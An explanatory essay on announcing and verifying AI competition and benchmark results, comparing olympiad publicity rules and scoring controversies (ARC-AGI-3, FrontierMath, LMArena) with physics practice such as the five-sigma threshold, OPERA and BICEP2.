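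The arrangements were otherwise fairly loose. When the committee first discussed them, its president, Sun Teck Tan, said that no company had signed an agreement and that protocols existed only for the company on site. Tan told the committee that two companies were competing remotely, but there were four by the time Tan addressed the national delegations, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). Several delegations were angry that they hadn't been told about the plan earlier. Australia, which had just hosted the IMO, mentioned companies' claims on social media about other competitions and asked the committee to enforce its publicity rules strongly.

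OpenAI was a new sponsor of the informatics olympiad, and AI companies were also paying for the AI contest. The treasurer described the sums as substantial but would not give figures. An organiser that relies on a company's money may find it awkward to reject that company's press release. But a sponsor also has a reason to keep to the terms, to protect its relationship with the organiser.

OpenAI, one of the online entrants, announced a gold-medal score on 11 August, two days after the wait ended. This is one case, but the same company had published its IMO result within an hour of the medals three weeks earlier.

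In an informal poll afterwards, delegates backed an AI competition by 32 votes to 1, with strong pressure to hold it only on site. The contest's scientific committee also recommended that IOI officially accept only on-site results. Making this a standing rule took longer. In February 2026 the committee had still not agreed to hold an AI contest that year, and it set up a working group (IOI, *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, 2026).

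### The AI olympiad withholds awards from private models

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), held in Astana from 2 to 8 August 2026, published rules for a separate track for AI models. Each organisation could enter up to three models. The first was free and each additional one cost €25,000, except that sponsors got two free. Only one model per organisation could be an internal model that the public could not use.

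The rules covered much of what sragavan99 had asked for. People could start a run, watch its output and restart a service that failed, but they could not correct or improve the answers. Companies had to declare any internet access, code execution, multiple agents or human-written prompts, among other resources, and IOAI expected them to publish the running time, the cost and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Each model had to produce a short report on every problem within half an hour after the day's contest ended.

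The official results came much later. The timetable allowed three weeks for further submissions, then up to a week each for a technical report, jury review and board approval. Awards and publicity would follow, up to six weeks after the contest. This wait allows time for checking and is about six times as long as the informatics olympiad's, which is for the contestants' sake.

No clause in the rules expressly forbids a company to announce its own score in the meantime. IOAI relies more on withholding awards, giving gold, silver and bronze only to models that are open to the public and whose results the jury can reproduce. An internal model gets only a percentile rank for reference, so the company could not truthfully claim an IOAI gold for it. IOAI also reserves for itself any comparison with the human contestants.

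Each participating organisation may nominate a representative to the jury, subject to approval. This weakens the checking, because a jury that includes employees of the entrants is not fully independent of them. The rules also state that a ranking does not certify a model, though a company's marketing may not make that distinction clear.

### The IMO in Shanghai, 2026

The 2026 IMO exams were on 15 and 16 July, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026), and the closing ceremony was on 20 July, according to IMO's *News* (2026). In its notice of the ceremony, IMO (2026) congratulated the contestants and thanked the coordinators but did not mention AI.

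Two days later, on Wednesday 22 July, Huawei announced its perfect score, as Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) reported. That evening, Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) covered the model from Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote.

As described in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the conditions for companies were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu says the organisers also graded the answers. If so, companies now had an official way to get a grade, which OpenAI says it did not have for ordinary-language answers a year earlier.

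None of the reported conditions required silence after the ceremony. The IMO may have dropped the idea of a week's wait, or the two companies may have ignored a request. The first seems more likely because the gap was two days, the same as Google left in 2025 with what it described as the board's permission. Both companies also openly cited the contest, and Xiaohongshu cited its official grading, which supports this explanation but does not prove it.

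Both companies openly cited the contest, and Xiaohongshu also cited its official grading. This also suggests that the request was dropped, but does not prove it.

Official grading did not prevent confusion about which system had earned the marks. Xiaohongshu's lab released dots3-note Preview on 14 August, and some coverage credited that model with the perfect score. Van Weelie (2026) pointed out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the score belonged to an internal branch of the model, running inside custom software that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The informatics olympiad's power to approve wording might have prevented this error, and under IOAI's rules the internal branch could not have won an award.

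### Why some companies waited

No company is known to have signed terms in 2025, so signed terms can't explain which companies waited. As far as the committee's minutes show, OpenAI kept to the informatics olympiad's date without signing anything. A signature might still help in a dispute about what somebody said, like the one that followed the IMO.

The informatics olympiad gave every company the same date and hour, which probably helped because it left little room for misunderstanding. The IMO's request, by contrast, reached the public in several versions. But OpenAI also sponsored the informatics olympiad and had just been through weeks of criticism. Either could have been enough to make it wait, and one announcement isn't enough evidence to tell these causes apart.

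Official grading gave companies the clearest reason to wait. Google waited while OpenAI got the weekend's headlines, and could then claim the first official gold-level grade for an AI system. OpenAI had no official grade coming, so it had nothing to lose by publishing. This reason to wait ends once a company has its grade, because the organisers then have nothing left to withhold. In both years, companies with official grades announced them two days after the ceremony.

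Organisers who want to give the students a full week could mark the answers promptly but release the marks to companies only on the chosen date. This would not stop a company willing to rely on its own marking, or an outsider such as Deedy Das, from announcing results earlier.

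## When physicists say they have made a discovery

Particle physicists, like AI laboratories, mostly decide for themselves when to announce a result. But they have agreed on how strong the evidence must be to call a result a "discovery", and journals help enforce this standard. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) reports that journals are very reluctant to print the word in a title, abstract or conclusion unless the result reaches five sigma.

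### Three sigma and five sigma

A new particle usually shows up as a surplus of some kind of collision. Suppose known processes should produce about 100 such collisions in a year. The actual count will differ from 100 by chance, typically by about 10. Physicists call this typical difference one standard deviation, or one sigma. A count of 130 is a three-sigma excess, and 150 is a five-sigma excess. By convention, a team may claim "evidence" for something new at three sigma and a "discovery" at five.

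If nothing new exists, chance alone produces an excess of at least three sigma with a probability of about 0.00135, or 1 in 740. For at least five sigma, the probability is about 0.00000029, or 1 in 3.5 million. These one-sided probabilities count only excesses, because a shortage of collisions would not suggest a new particle.

These numbers give the chance of seeing such data if there is nothing to discover. People often misread them as the chance that the discovery is false, which can be very different. In an example from Lyons, an experiment is expected to record 10 events without a new particle and 100 with it, and it records 31. That is a 5.3-sigma excess, enough for a discovery. Yet the explanation without the particle fits the data about 100 million times better, because 31 is so far short of 100.

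Lyons gives the traditional reasons for such a strict threshold. Many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared with more data. Physicists search in many places, which makes a chance effect more likely. Some claims are improbable and need stronger evidence. A team may also underestimate its systematic errors, which come from instruments and assumptions rather than from chance. If systematic errors dominate a measurement and are twice as large as the team thought, a five-sigma result is really only 2.5 sigma, and the probability of a fluke rises about 20,000-fold.

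These reasons don't apply equally to every experiment, so many specialists dislike using one threshold for all experiments. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the rule mainly to a "fairly crude" correction for searching in many places, and objects that many physicists now apply it without knowing this. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) argues that, after a reasonable correction of that kind, chance becomes an implausible explanation at closer to three sigma. Lyons suggests a sliding scale instead, with three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, five for the Higgs boson, seven for a whole new family of particles, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

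Physicists have kept a single threshold anyway. The rule is blunt, but a team that has just found something exciting cannot easily judge how surprising its result is, and a threshold set years earlier leaves the team less to argue about.

### The look-elsewhere effect

The look-elsewhere effect is the rise in the chance of a false positive when many places are searched for a signal. The correction takes three steps. Let p be the probability that chance produces a large enough excess in one particular place. That place then stays quiet with probability 1 − p. If N places are independent of each other, all of them stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them produces a false signal is therefore

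P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If physicists search 100 independent places for a bump, the probability that chance alone produces one of at least three sigma somewhere is P = 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^100, or about 12.6%. A three-sigma bump found this way therefore has an overall significance of only about 1.1 sigma.

| Independent places searched | Chance of a three-sigma excess somewhere | Chance of a five-sigma excess somewhere |
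|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.03% |

The last column shows that a false alarm at five sigma is rare even after a thousand searches, which is why the threshold works as a rough correction for searching many times.

Physicists call the probability of an excess at one chosen place "local" and the probability of an equally strong excess anywhere in the search "global". The ratio of global to local is the trial factor. According to *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), it was about 20 to 30 in the searches for the Higgs boson. It can be larger than the number of separate regions searched, because a bump can sit anywhere within a region. For the common case, *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010) derives the approximation 1 + √(π/2) × N × Z, where N is the effective number of independent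 regions and Z is the local significance in sigmas. With ten regions and a four-sigma bump, the trial factor is about 51.

A bump in data from 2015 shows how much the correction can matter. In seminars at the end of that year, the teams behind ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, showed a surplus of photon pairs with a combined mass of around 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. No established theory had predicted a particle there. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) gave local significances of 3.8 and 3.9 sigma in two versions of the search, and a global significance of 2.1 sigma for both. The probability of a fluke at least this strong is about 1 in 21,000 at 3.9 sigma and about 1 in 56 at 2.1 sigma.

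ATLAS found the global figure by simulation. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) explains that the team generated many imaginary datasets containing no new particle, searched each one for the mass and width with the largest excess, and compared those excesses with the real one. The CMS bump was weaker, at 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 globally, but it appeared at about the same mass, which was a good reason to take it seriously. However, *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2016) soon showed that a more flexible description of the ordinary photon pairs cut the local significance in ATLAS from 3.9 sigma to 2. Neither team had claimed a discovery, so neither had to withdraw one when the data from summer 2016 showed no noticeable excess at 750 GeV.

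The correction depends on what counts as "elsewhere". Lyons lists several possibilities: any reasonable mass, anywhere in the same analysis, or anywhere in all the collaboration's analyses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) adds repeated checks over time, since a team that checks its data every month has more chances to see a fluctuation than one that looks once. No formula determines which definition to use, so Lyons asks teams to choose one before they analyse the data and to state it when they publish.

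### Blind analysis, review and LIGO's planted signal

The formula can't account for searches that physicists don't realize they made. A physicist who watches a bump while deciding which collisions to discard may stop adjusting when the bump looks best, without intending to cheat. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the part of the data where the signal would appear, or by adding a secret number to the result. The analysts make every choice using simulations and the rest of the data before uncovering the result, and they agree to report it whatever it is.

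The LIGO and Virgo collaborations went further and hid whether a signal was real. A few members were allowed to insert fake gravitational waves into the data, or insert none, and record what they had done in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal like one from two merging stars or black holes. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog.

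The team first had to estimate how often noise could imitate the signal known as the Big Dog. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. A real wave reaches LIGO's two sites, in Washington State and Louisiana, at almost the same time. The team therefore shifted one site's record against the other's in five-second steps, so that any match had to be a coincidence. Four months of data, shifted in every possible way, gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. Five coincidences were at least as strong as the Big Dog, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because the team had searched three mass ranges and two combinations of detectors, it multiplied this rate by a trial factor of six, which gave about one in 7,000 years. The probability of such a false alarm during the observed period was 0.00007, or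 about 3.8 sigma. The title of the draft paper began with "Evidence".

A separate detection committee then rechecked the work and voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and another 100 on a video link, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake. According to LIGO, the recovered details were also partly wrong. The analysts had inferred two black holes, but the people who planted the signal had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else in the sky. The old software used to create the signal contained two errors, and the analysis gave the right answers once the team allowed for them.

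The collaborations were right to accept the fake signal, because it closely imitated a real wave. The exercise was therefore a much better test of whether they could recognise a signal than of whether they would reject a faulty instrument. It also affected how people worked. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe the temptation to stay up all night promoting a possible Nobel Prize, or to dismiss the signal as a plant and get some sleep. Because the signal could have been real or fake, both enthusiasts and sceptics had reason to doubt their view. The whole process took six months. The collaborations published a real signal five months after it arrived on 14 September 2015.

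### OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos

OPERA was an underground detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam that CERN produced 730 km away. Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives the original result, in which more than 15,000 neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 6.9 and a systematic error of 7.4. On that measurement, they were faster than light by about 25 parts per million. Adding the two errors in quadrature gives 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result stood at about six sigma.

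The OPERA team announced its result cautiously. It posted a paper on 22 September 2011 and held a public seminar at CERN the next day. CERN's press release, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, called for independent measurements and quoted the team's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, who said that "many months of studies and cross checks" had turned up no instrumental fault. The team deliberately offered no theory in the paper to explain the result. It was still a big story. Physics Today's *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (2011) records that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran it before the seminar, though the *Times* warned that the "if" was enormous.

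In November OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN and got the same result from about 20 neutrinos. This ruled out an error in the neutrinos' departure times, but the repeat used the same clock at Gran Sasso, which was the source of the error.

The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) explains the fault. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time from a satellite receiver on the surface to the master clock underground. A poor connection reduced the light reaching the clock, so the electronics took longer to respond. The clock ran 73 nanoseconds late and recorded each neutrino as arriving that much too early. The team also found that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which pushed the result the other way. With both corrections, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds,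 less than the measurement error.

The team had last measured the fibre's delay in 2007. Records of cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector show that the fault began around August 2008 and lasted until December 2011, so it affected all the data behind the announcement. Months of other checks missed the fault, but measuring the delay again before the seminar would have exposed it.

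Outside groups confirmed the correction. In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, reported seven neutrinos from the same beam, all travelling at a speed consistent with light's. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso had obtained the same result. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reported OPERA's new measurement, a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds between the travel times of neutrinos and light, with a systematic error of 3 nanoseconds.

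A stricter statistical threshold would not have caught OPERA's error. With unlimited data, the statistical error would have shrunk to nothing, leaving a discrepancy of 60.7 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds. That is 8.2 sigma, enough to pass even the level Lyons later suggested for such a claim. The seven neutrinos in ICARUS were better evidence than another 15,000 in OPERA would have been, because a different clock had timed them.

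### BICEP2 and the dust

BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, studied the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Many cosmologists think the universe went through inflation, an extremely rapid expansion in its first instant. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of that light. BICEP2 found a swirling pattern. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) put the strength of the waves, a ratio called r, at 0.20 and rejected a value of zero at 7.0 sigma.

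The Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics invited reporters to a press conference on 17 March 2014 "to announce a major discovery" (SpaceRef, *March 17th Press Conference on Major Discovery at Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics*). Researchers said that day that BICEP2 had found the first direct evidence of cosmic inflation. A journal published their paper three months later, on 19 June.

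Dust in our own galaxy can produce the same pattern. Dust shines more brightly at higher frequencies, so a telescope that observes at several frequencies can tell it from ancient light. BICEP2 observed at only one. The team relied on existing models of the dust, which predicted a signal five to ten times too weak to explain what BICEP2 saw. One of these models assumed that 5% of the dust's light was polarised, but 13% would have explained the whole signal. The team also compared its map with an older one at a second frequency, which counted against dust by only 1.7 sigma.

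The seven-sigma result came from comparing gravitational waves with no gravitational waves, on the assumption that dust contributed nothing. To support the headline claim about inflation, the team also had to exclude dust, and its best direct test for doing so fell well short of even three sigma, the threshold for "evidence".

As early as May 2014, researchers outside the BICEP2 team warned in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* that a patch of sky with little dust could still have strongly polarised dust. By the time the BICEP2 paper was published, the team had dropped one dust model based on information from conference talks and conceded in the abstract that dust might account for the entire signal. In September, according to the French space research institute IAS, the team behind Planck, a European satellite that observed at several frequencies, reported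 that the signal from polarised dust across the whole sky was at least as strong as the BICEP2 signal.

The two teams then combined their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) found strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for the gravitational waves, and set an upper limit of 0.12 on r. This removed the support for the claim but did not show that the waves don't exist. The original news story, *Physicists Find Evidence of Cosmic Inflation* (Carey, 2014), now carries a note that the interpretation of the data has changed. Dust remains difficult to model. *Do We Have Sufficient Knowledge of the Galactic Foreground Emission* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the usual simplified descriptions still fail and that experiments need to observe at more frequencies.

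BICEP2 had checked its result extensively. The same pattern appeared in early data from the Keck Array, a set of similar telescopes, which was good evidence that the instrument worked. But those data were taken at the same frequency, so the Keck Array would have detected the same dust. The team could have waited six months for Planck's measurement, or announced an unexplained pattern in March and left inflation out of the headline. OPERA took the second course with its neutrinos, so it had much less to retract when its measurement also proved wrong.

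### The best of twenty AI models

Suppose an AI laboratory trains twenty variants of a model, tests each on 100 questions and announces the highest score. Each variant has a true success rate of 60%, and their errors are independent.

One variant's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should be about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or 69%. The look-elsewhere formula gives a similar result. A single variant has only about a 4% chance of scoring 69% or more, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 1 − (1 − 0.04)^20, or about 56%.

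The laboratory could report its 69% truthfully and still mislead readers. A rival that tested one model with a true rate of 65% would probably appear to be behind. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on 100 new questions, where its expected score falls to 60%. A longer test also helps, because with 1,000 questions for each variant the expected best score is about 63%. The laboratory could also publish all twenty scores.

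Real variants usually answer the same questions, so their errors are not independent. If half the variation in their scores came from luck they all shared, such as an unusually easy set of questions, the expected best score would be about 66.5%. The size of the effect depends on details that perhaps only the laboratory knows.

The calculation applies to any announced score that someone chose from several, whether the scores came from different model versions, prompts, repeated runs or benchmarks. It matters most when a company claims to lead a rival by a few points on a short test. Choosing the best score can't explain a very large gap, since a variant with a true rate of 60% would have to score more than six standard deviations above its average to reach 90%. The same bias can arise across companies. If twenty laboratories each test one model once and reporters write about the winner, the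 winning score will tend to be too high.

It also applies to some scientific discoveries. If a model proposes 3,000 medicines and a laboratory tests each to a three-sigma standard, about four useless ones should pass by chance.

Correcting for selection does not remove the kind of error behind the OPERA and BICEP2 results. A faulty grading program could add ten points to every run, and repeating the test with the same program would reproduce the error, as OPERA's November measurement did. A model that had seen the questions in training could score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, much as dust produced BICEP2's pattern without inflation. More questions would make either result look more certain. Catching such errors requires a different grading program or new questions, and only the developer can run that second experiment on an unreleased model.

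A single proof is different because it needs no correction for the model's failures on other problems. If a laboratory tries 4,000 problems and proves one, that proof is as valid as if the laboratory had tried only that problem. The same is true of a working attack on a piece of software, and in both cases the number of attempts matters only for judging the model.

A false proof can still be selected if the checkers make mistakes. Suppose a referee misses the mistake in one in 100 wrong proofs. If a laboratory sends out 100 wrong proofs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100, or about 63%. A formal proof, such as one written in Lean, largely removes this problem. For proofs that only people have read, a laboratory could estimate the referees' error rate by planting some with known mistakes, much as LIGO planted its signal.

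## Checking benchmark scores

When a laboratory retests its best-scoring model on new questions, readers have to trust its report of the second test too. Outsiders can check a score in several ways, but each catches different errors, so a verified score can still mislead.

### What each check rules out

A score can mislead even if nobody made it up. The model may have seen the questions in training. The laboratory may have chosen a test setup that suits its own model, or run many tests and reported only the best result. Whoever checked the score may also have wanted it to be high.

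A laboratory's own score is some evidence, though not conclusive. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA found that companies' figures mostly agreed with Epoch's. A more common problem is that companies use different questions and prompts. This is one reason the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, publishes scores it has verified itself.

Outside graders paid by the laboratory can rule out generous marking. This helps with essays and proofs, but hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Graders see only the answers they receive, so the former medallists who marked OpenAI's olympiad answers in 2025 could not tell from those answers how many others the model had written.

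The owner of a benchmark can make memorised answers much less likely by keeping the questions secret and running the model itself. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared scores on public and hidden puzzles. Claude 3.5 scored 21% on the public puzzles and 14% on the hidden ones, GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%, and a program that had won an earlier competition scored 39% and 17%. Memorising may not explain the whole difference, since ARC Prize now describes the hidden puzzles in that version as harder. But an approach by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the hidden ones, so a lower score on the hidden puzzles was not inevitable.

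Once a company releases a model, anyone can repeat the test and vary the setup, but most people can use only the public questions, which may have been in the model's training data. If the benchmark's owner published the hidden questions, later models could be trained on those too. Public repeats of the test therefore can't replace a test on hidden questions.

| Who checks | Leaked questions | Chosen test setup | Selective reporting | Conflict of interest |
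|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Possible | Possible | Possible | Direct |
| Graders it pays | Possible | Possible | Possible | Smaller, but the laboratory chose them |
| The benchmark's owner, with hidden questions | Unlikely unless the questions get out | Possible if the owner accepts the laboratory's setup | Possible, since the laboratory can choose which models to offer | Depends on who funds the owner |
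| Anyone, with a released model | Possible if the questions are public | Easy to detect | Hard to keep up once many people test | Small |

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that need very little knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes them as relying on basic concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four. In the first two versions, a model sees examples of a pattern and has to produce the right grid of colours. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays small games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

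ARC Prize publishes its testing policy. For a commercial model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. ARC Prize chooses the model. It takes public models from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with so many customers is under pressure to build models that do more than pass the test.
2. The company agrees not to retain the test data. The hidden tasks have to pass through the company's computers, so ARC Prize calls them "semi-private" and accepts that some may leak over time.
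3. Staff write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. They leave web search and other tools off unless the file states otherwise.
4. They run the test once at each reasoning level they have chosen, and do not average repeated runs. A run may cost at most $10,000. Tasks that the model fails to finish count as wrong, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.
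5. They watch the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks. If it narrows over time, the hidden tasks may have leaked. ARC Prize also brings out a new version of the test about once a year.
6. They publish the score within 30 days of finishing, or within 30 days of the model's release if it was unreleased when they tested it. For ARC-AGI-3 they also publish a replay of each game.

AI laboratories are among ARC Prize's donors. The foundation discloses their donations, gives sponsors no say over what it tests or when it publishes, and requires staff with a personal interest in a laboratory to stay out of decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the policy, though not each result. These precautions are sensible, but the deadline for publishing an unreleased model's score is counted from the model's release, so no deadline applies if the company shelves the model after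 a poor score.

Outside developers can get a stricter check if they publish their whole solution. The foundation's staff read the code, swap in the hidden tasks and run it themselves. ARC Prize also holds a competition with a more closely guarded set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Such a result is protected in both ways, because the questions were hidden and anyone can run the program. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not offer this for their best models without giving the models away.

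### One model with two verified scores

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 made its models look worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

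ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Both positions are reasonable, because a common setup is the natural way to compare models but can penalise a model trained to work differently. OpenAI's evidence was fairly weak on its own, since the company had run the test on public games.

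ARC Prize then tested the point on hidden games and reported the September 2026 results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapted setup that used OpenAI's memory features. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points above its best standard score.

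A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same split. In November, it scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One newspaper could report that AI has mastered the test while another reports that the best model still falls about 30 points short, and both could cite the same trusted source. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted score is a better guide to what a customer can get from this model, since the adapted setup relies on documented features that any developer can use.

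Comparing scores from different setups misleads readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread, and admits that TNW had published it too. Astra's score came from the adapted setup, while Sol's came from the standard one. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI had made the mistake easy because the opening of its *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% without naming the setup.

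ARC Prize promises in its policy to label the setup for each ARC-AGI-3 result, but its *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column without naming a setup.

The choice of reasoning level is a smaller problem. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels on each setup, and the 99.9% was the best of the twelve results. At maximum effort, the model scored 98.6% on the adapted setup. That difference hardly matters, but scores on the standard setup ran from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a company free to choose the level could report very different results. A company can also choose which benchmarks to show, and no benchmark's owner can prevent it from picking the flattering ones. Mowshowitz describes the graphs in OpenAI's November launch as somewhat selected in this way.

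### FrontierMath and the two versions of o3

Hidden questions give little protection if the company whose model is being tested has them. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored more than 25%. No earlier model had scored much above 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

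Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said in January 2025 that its contract with OpenAI had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 launch. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake. Epoch AI could not yet confirm the score independently because it was still preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

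After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. Epoch suggested that the gap might be due to OpenAI using a more powerful internal setup, giving the model more computing time, or testing it on a different set of problems (one test used 180 and the other 290). ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, confirmed that the public version was a different model, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use.

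None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. If it had, the released version would probably have benefited too. OpenAI had also said in December that the 25% score took a lot of computing power, and its chart had included a lower figure close to the one Epoch AI later found. The December announcement was therefore defensible as a statement about an experimental system, but it was a poor forecast of what customers would get four months later. A check by the benchmark's owner in December would not have made it a better forecast. ARC Prize ran its own test on hidden puzzles that month and got 75.7%, but the released o3 scored only 53% at its medium setting.

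Epoch AI now runs FrontierMath itself, with its own code, and discloses OpenAI's ownership and access when it reports results. It also withholds some solutions from OpenAI and compares scores on the two groups of problems. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. It solved 10 of the 20 problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld, but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. Memorised solutions would have produced the opposite pattern. This test takes little effort and is fairly convincing, and any benchmark with a sponsor could copy it. It doesn't help once a benchmark has become too easy, though. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

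### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, a public website, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Nobody can leak the questions in advance, but a company can tune a model to please the voters.

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second in LMArena's ranking. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests for people to examine, and promised to revise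 its policy. Meta denied having trained on test questions. TNW reports that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later said the company had fudged the results.

Better labelling would have fixed the mismatch between the two versions, but not how Meta chose the one it submitted. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues published later that month, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. Companies could publish the best score and withhold the rest, which is the same selection problem as with the best of twenty models. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models and got different ratings.

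They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. A company can use that data to learn what voters like. In the study's experiment, training on it improved a model's results by up to 112% on a test built from similar questions.

LMArena disputed several of the figures and defended private testing, which it said was open to every company. It also argued that a lucky rating fades once a model is public and new votes come in. That argument works for the long-run ranking, but companies announce their results on launch day, before many new votes have arrived. New votes also don't remove the advantage of trying 27 variants to find the one voters really prefer. That advantage is real, but it reflects voters' tastes more than the model's ability.

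The researchers asked LMArena to limit the number of private variants and stop companies from withdrawing scores. LMArena refused to publish scores for unreleased models, saying that nobody else could test them, but agreed to change how it chooses which models appear in contests. The rule changes therefore dealt more with labelling and the unequal share of contests than with companies choosing which scores to publish. A compromise would be to publish the number of variants each company tried without naming them. Readers could then judge how much luck might have helped, and the company would reveal very little about its plans.

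### Slow, costly and by permission

Outside testing is expensive. ARC Prize reported twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, which would have cost about $359,000 in total at retail prices. Each run cost at least $17,332, over ARC Prize's own limit of $10,000. Few university groups could pay this much, and a tester that relies on free credits from the model's developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

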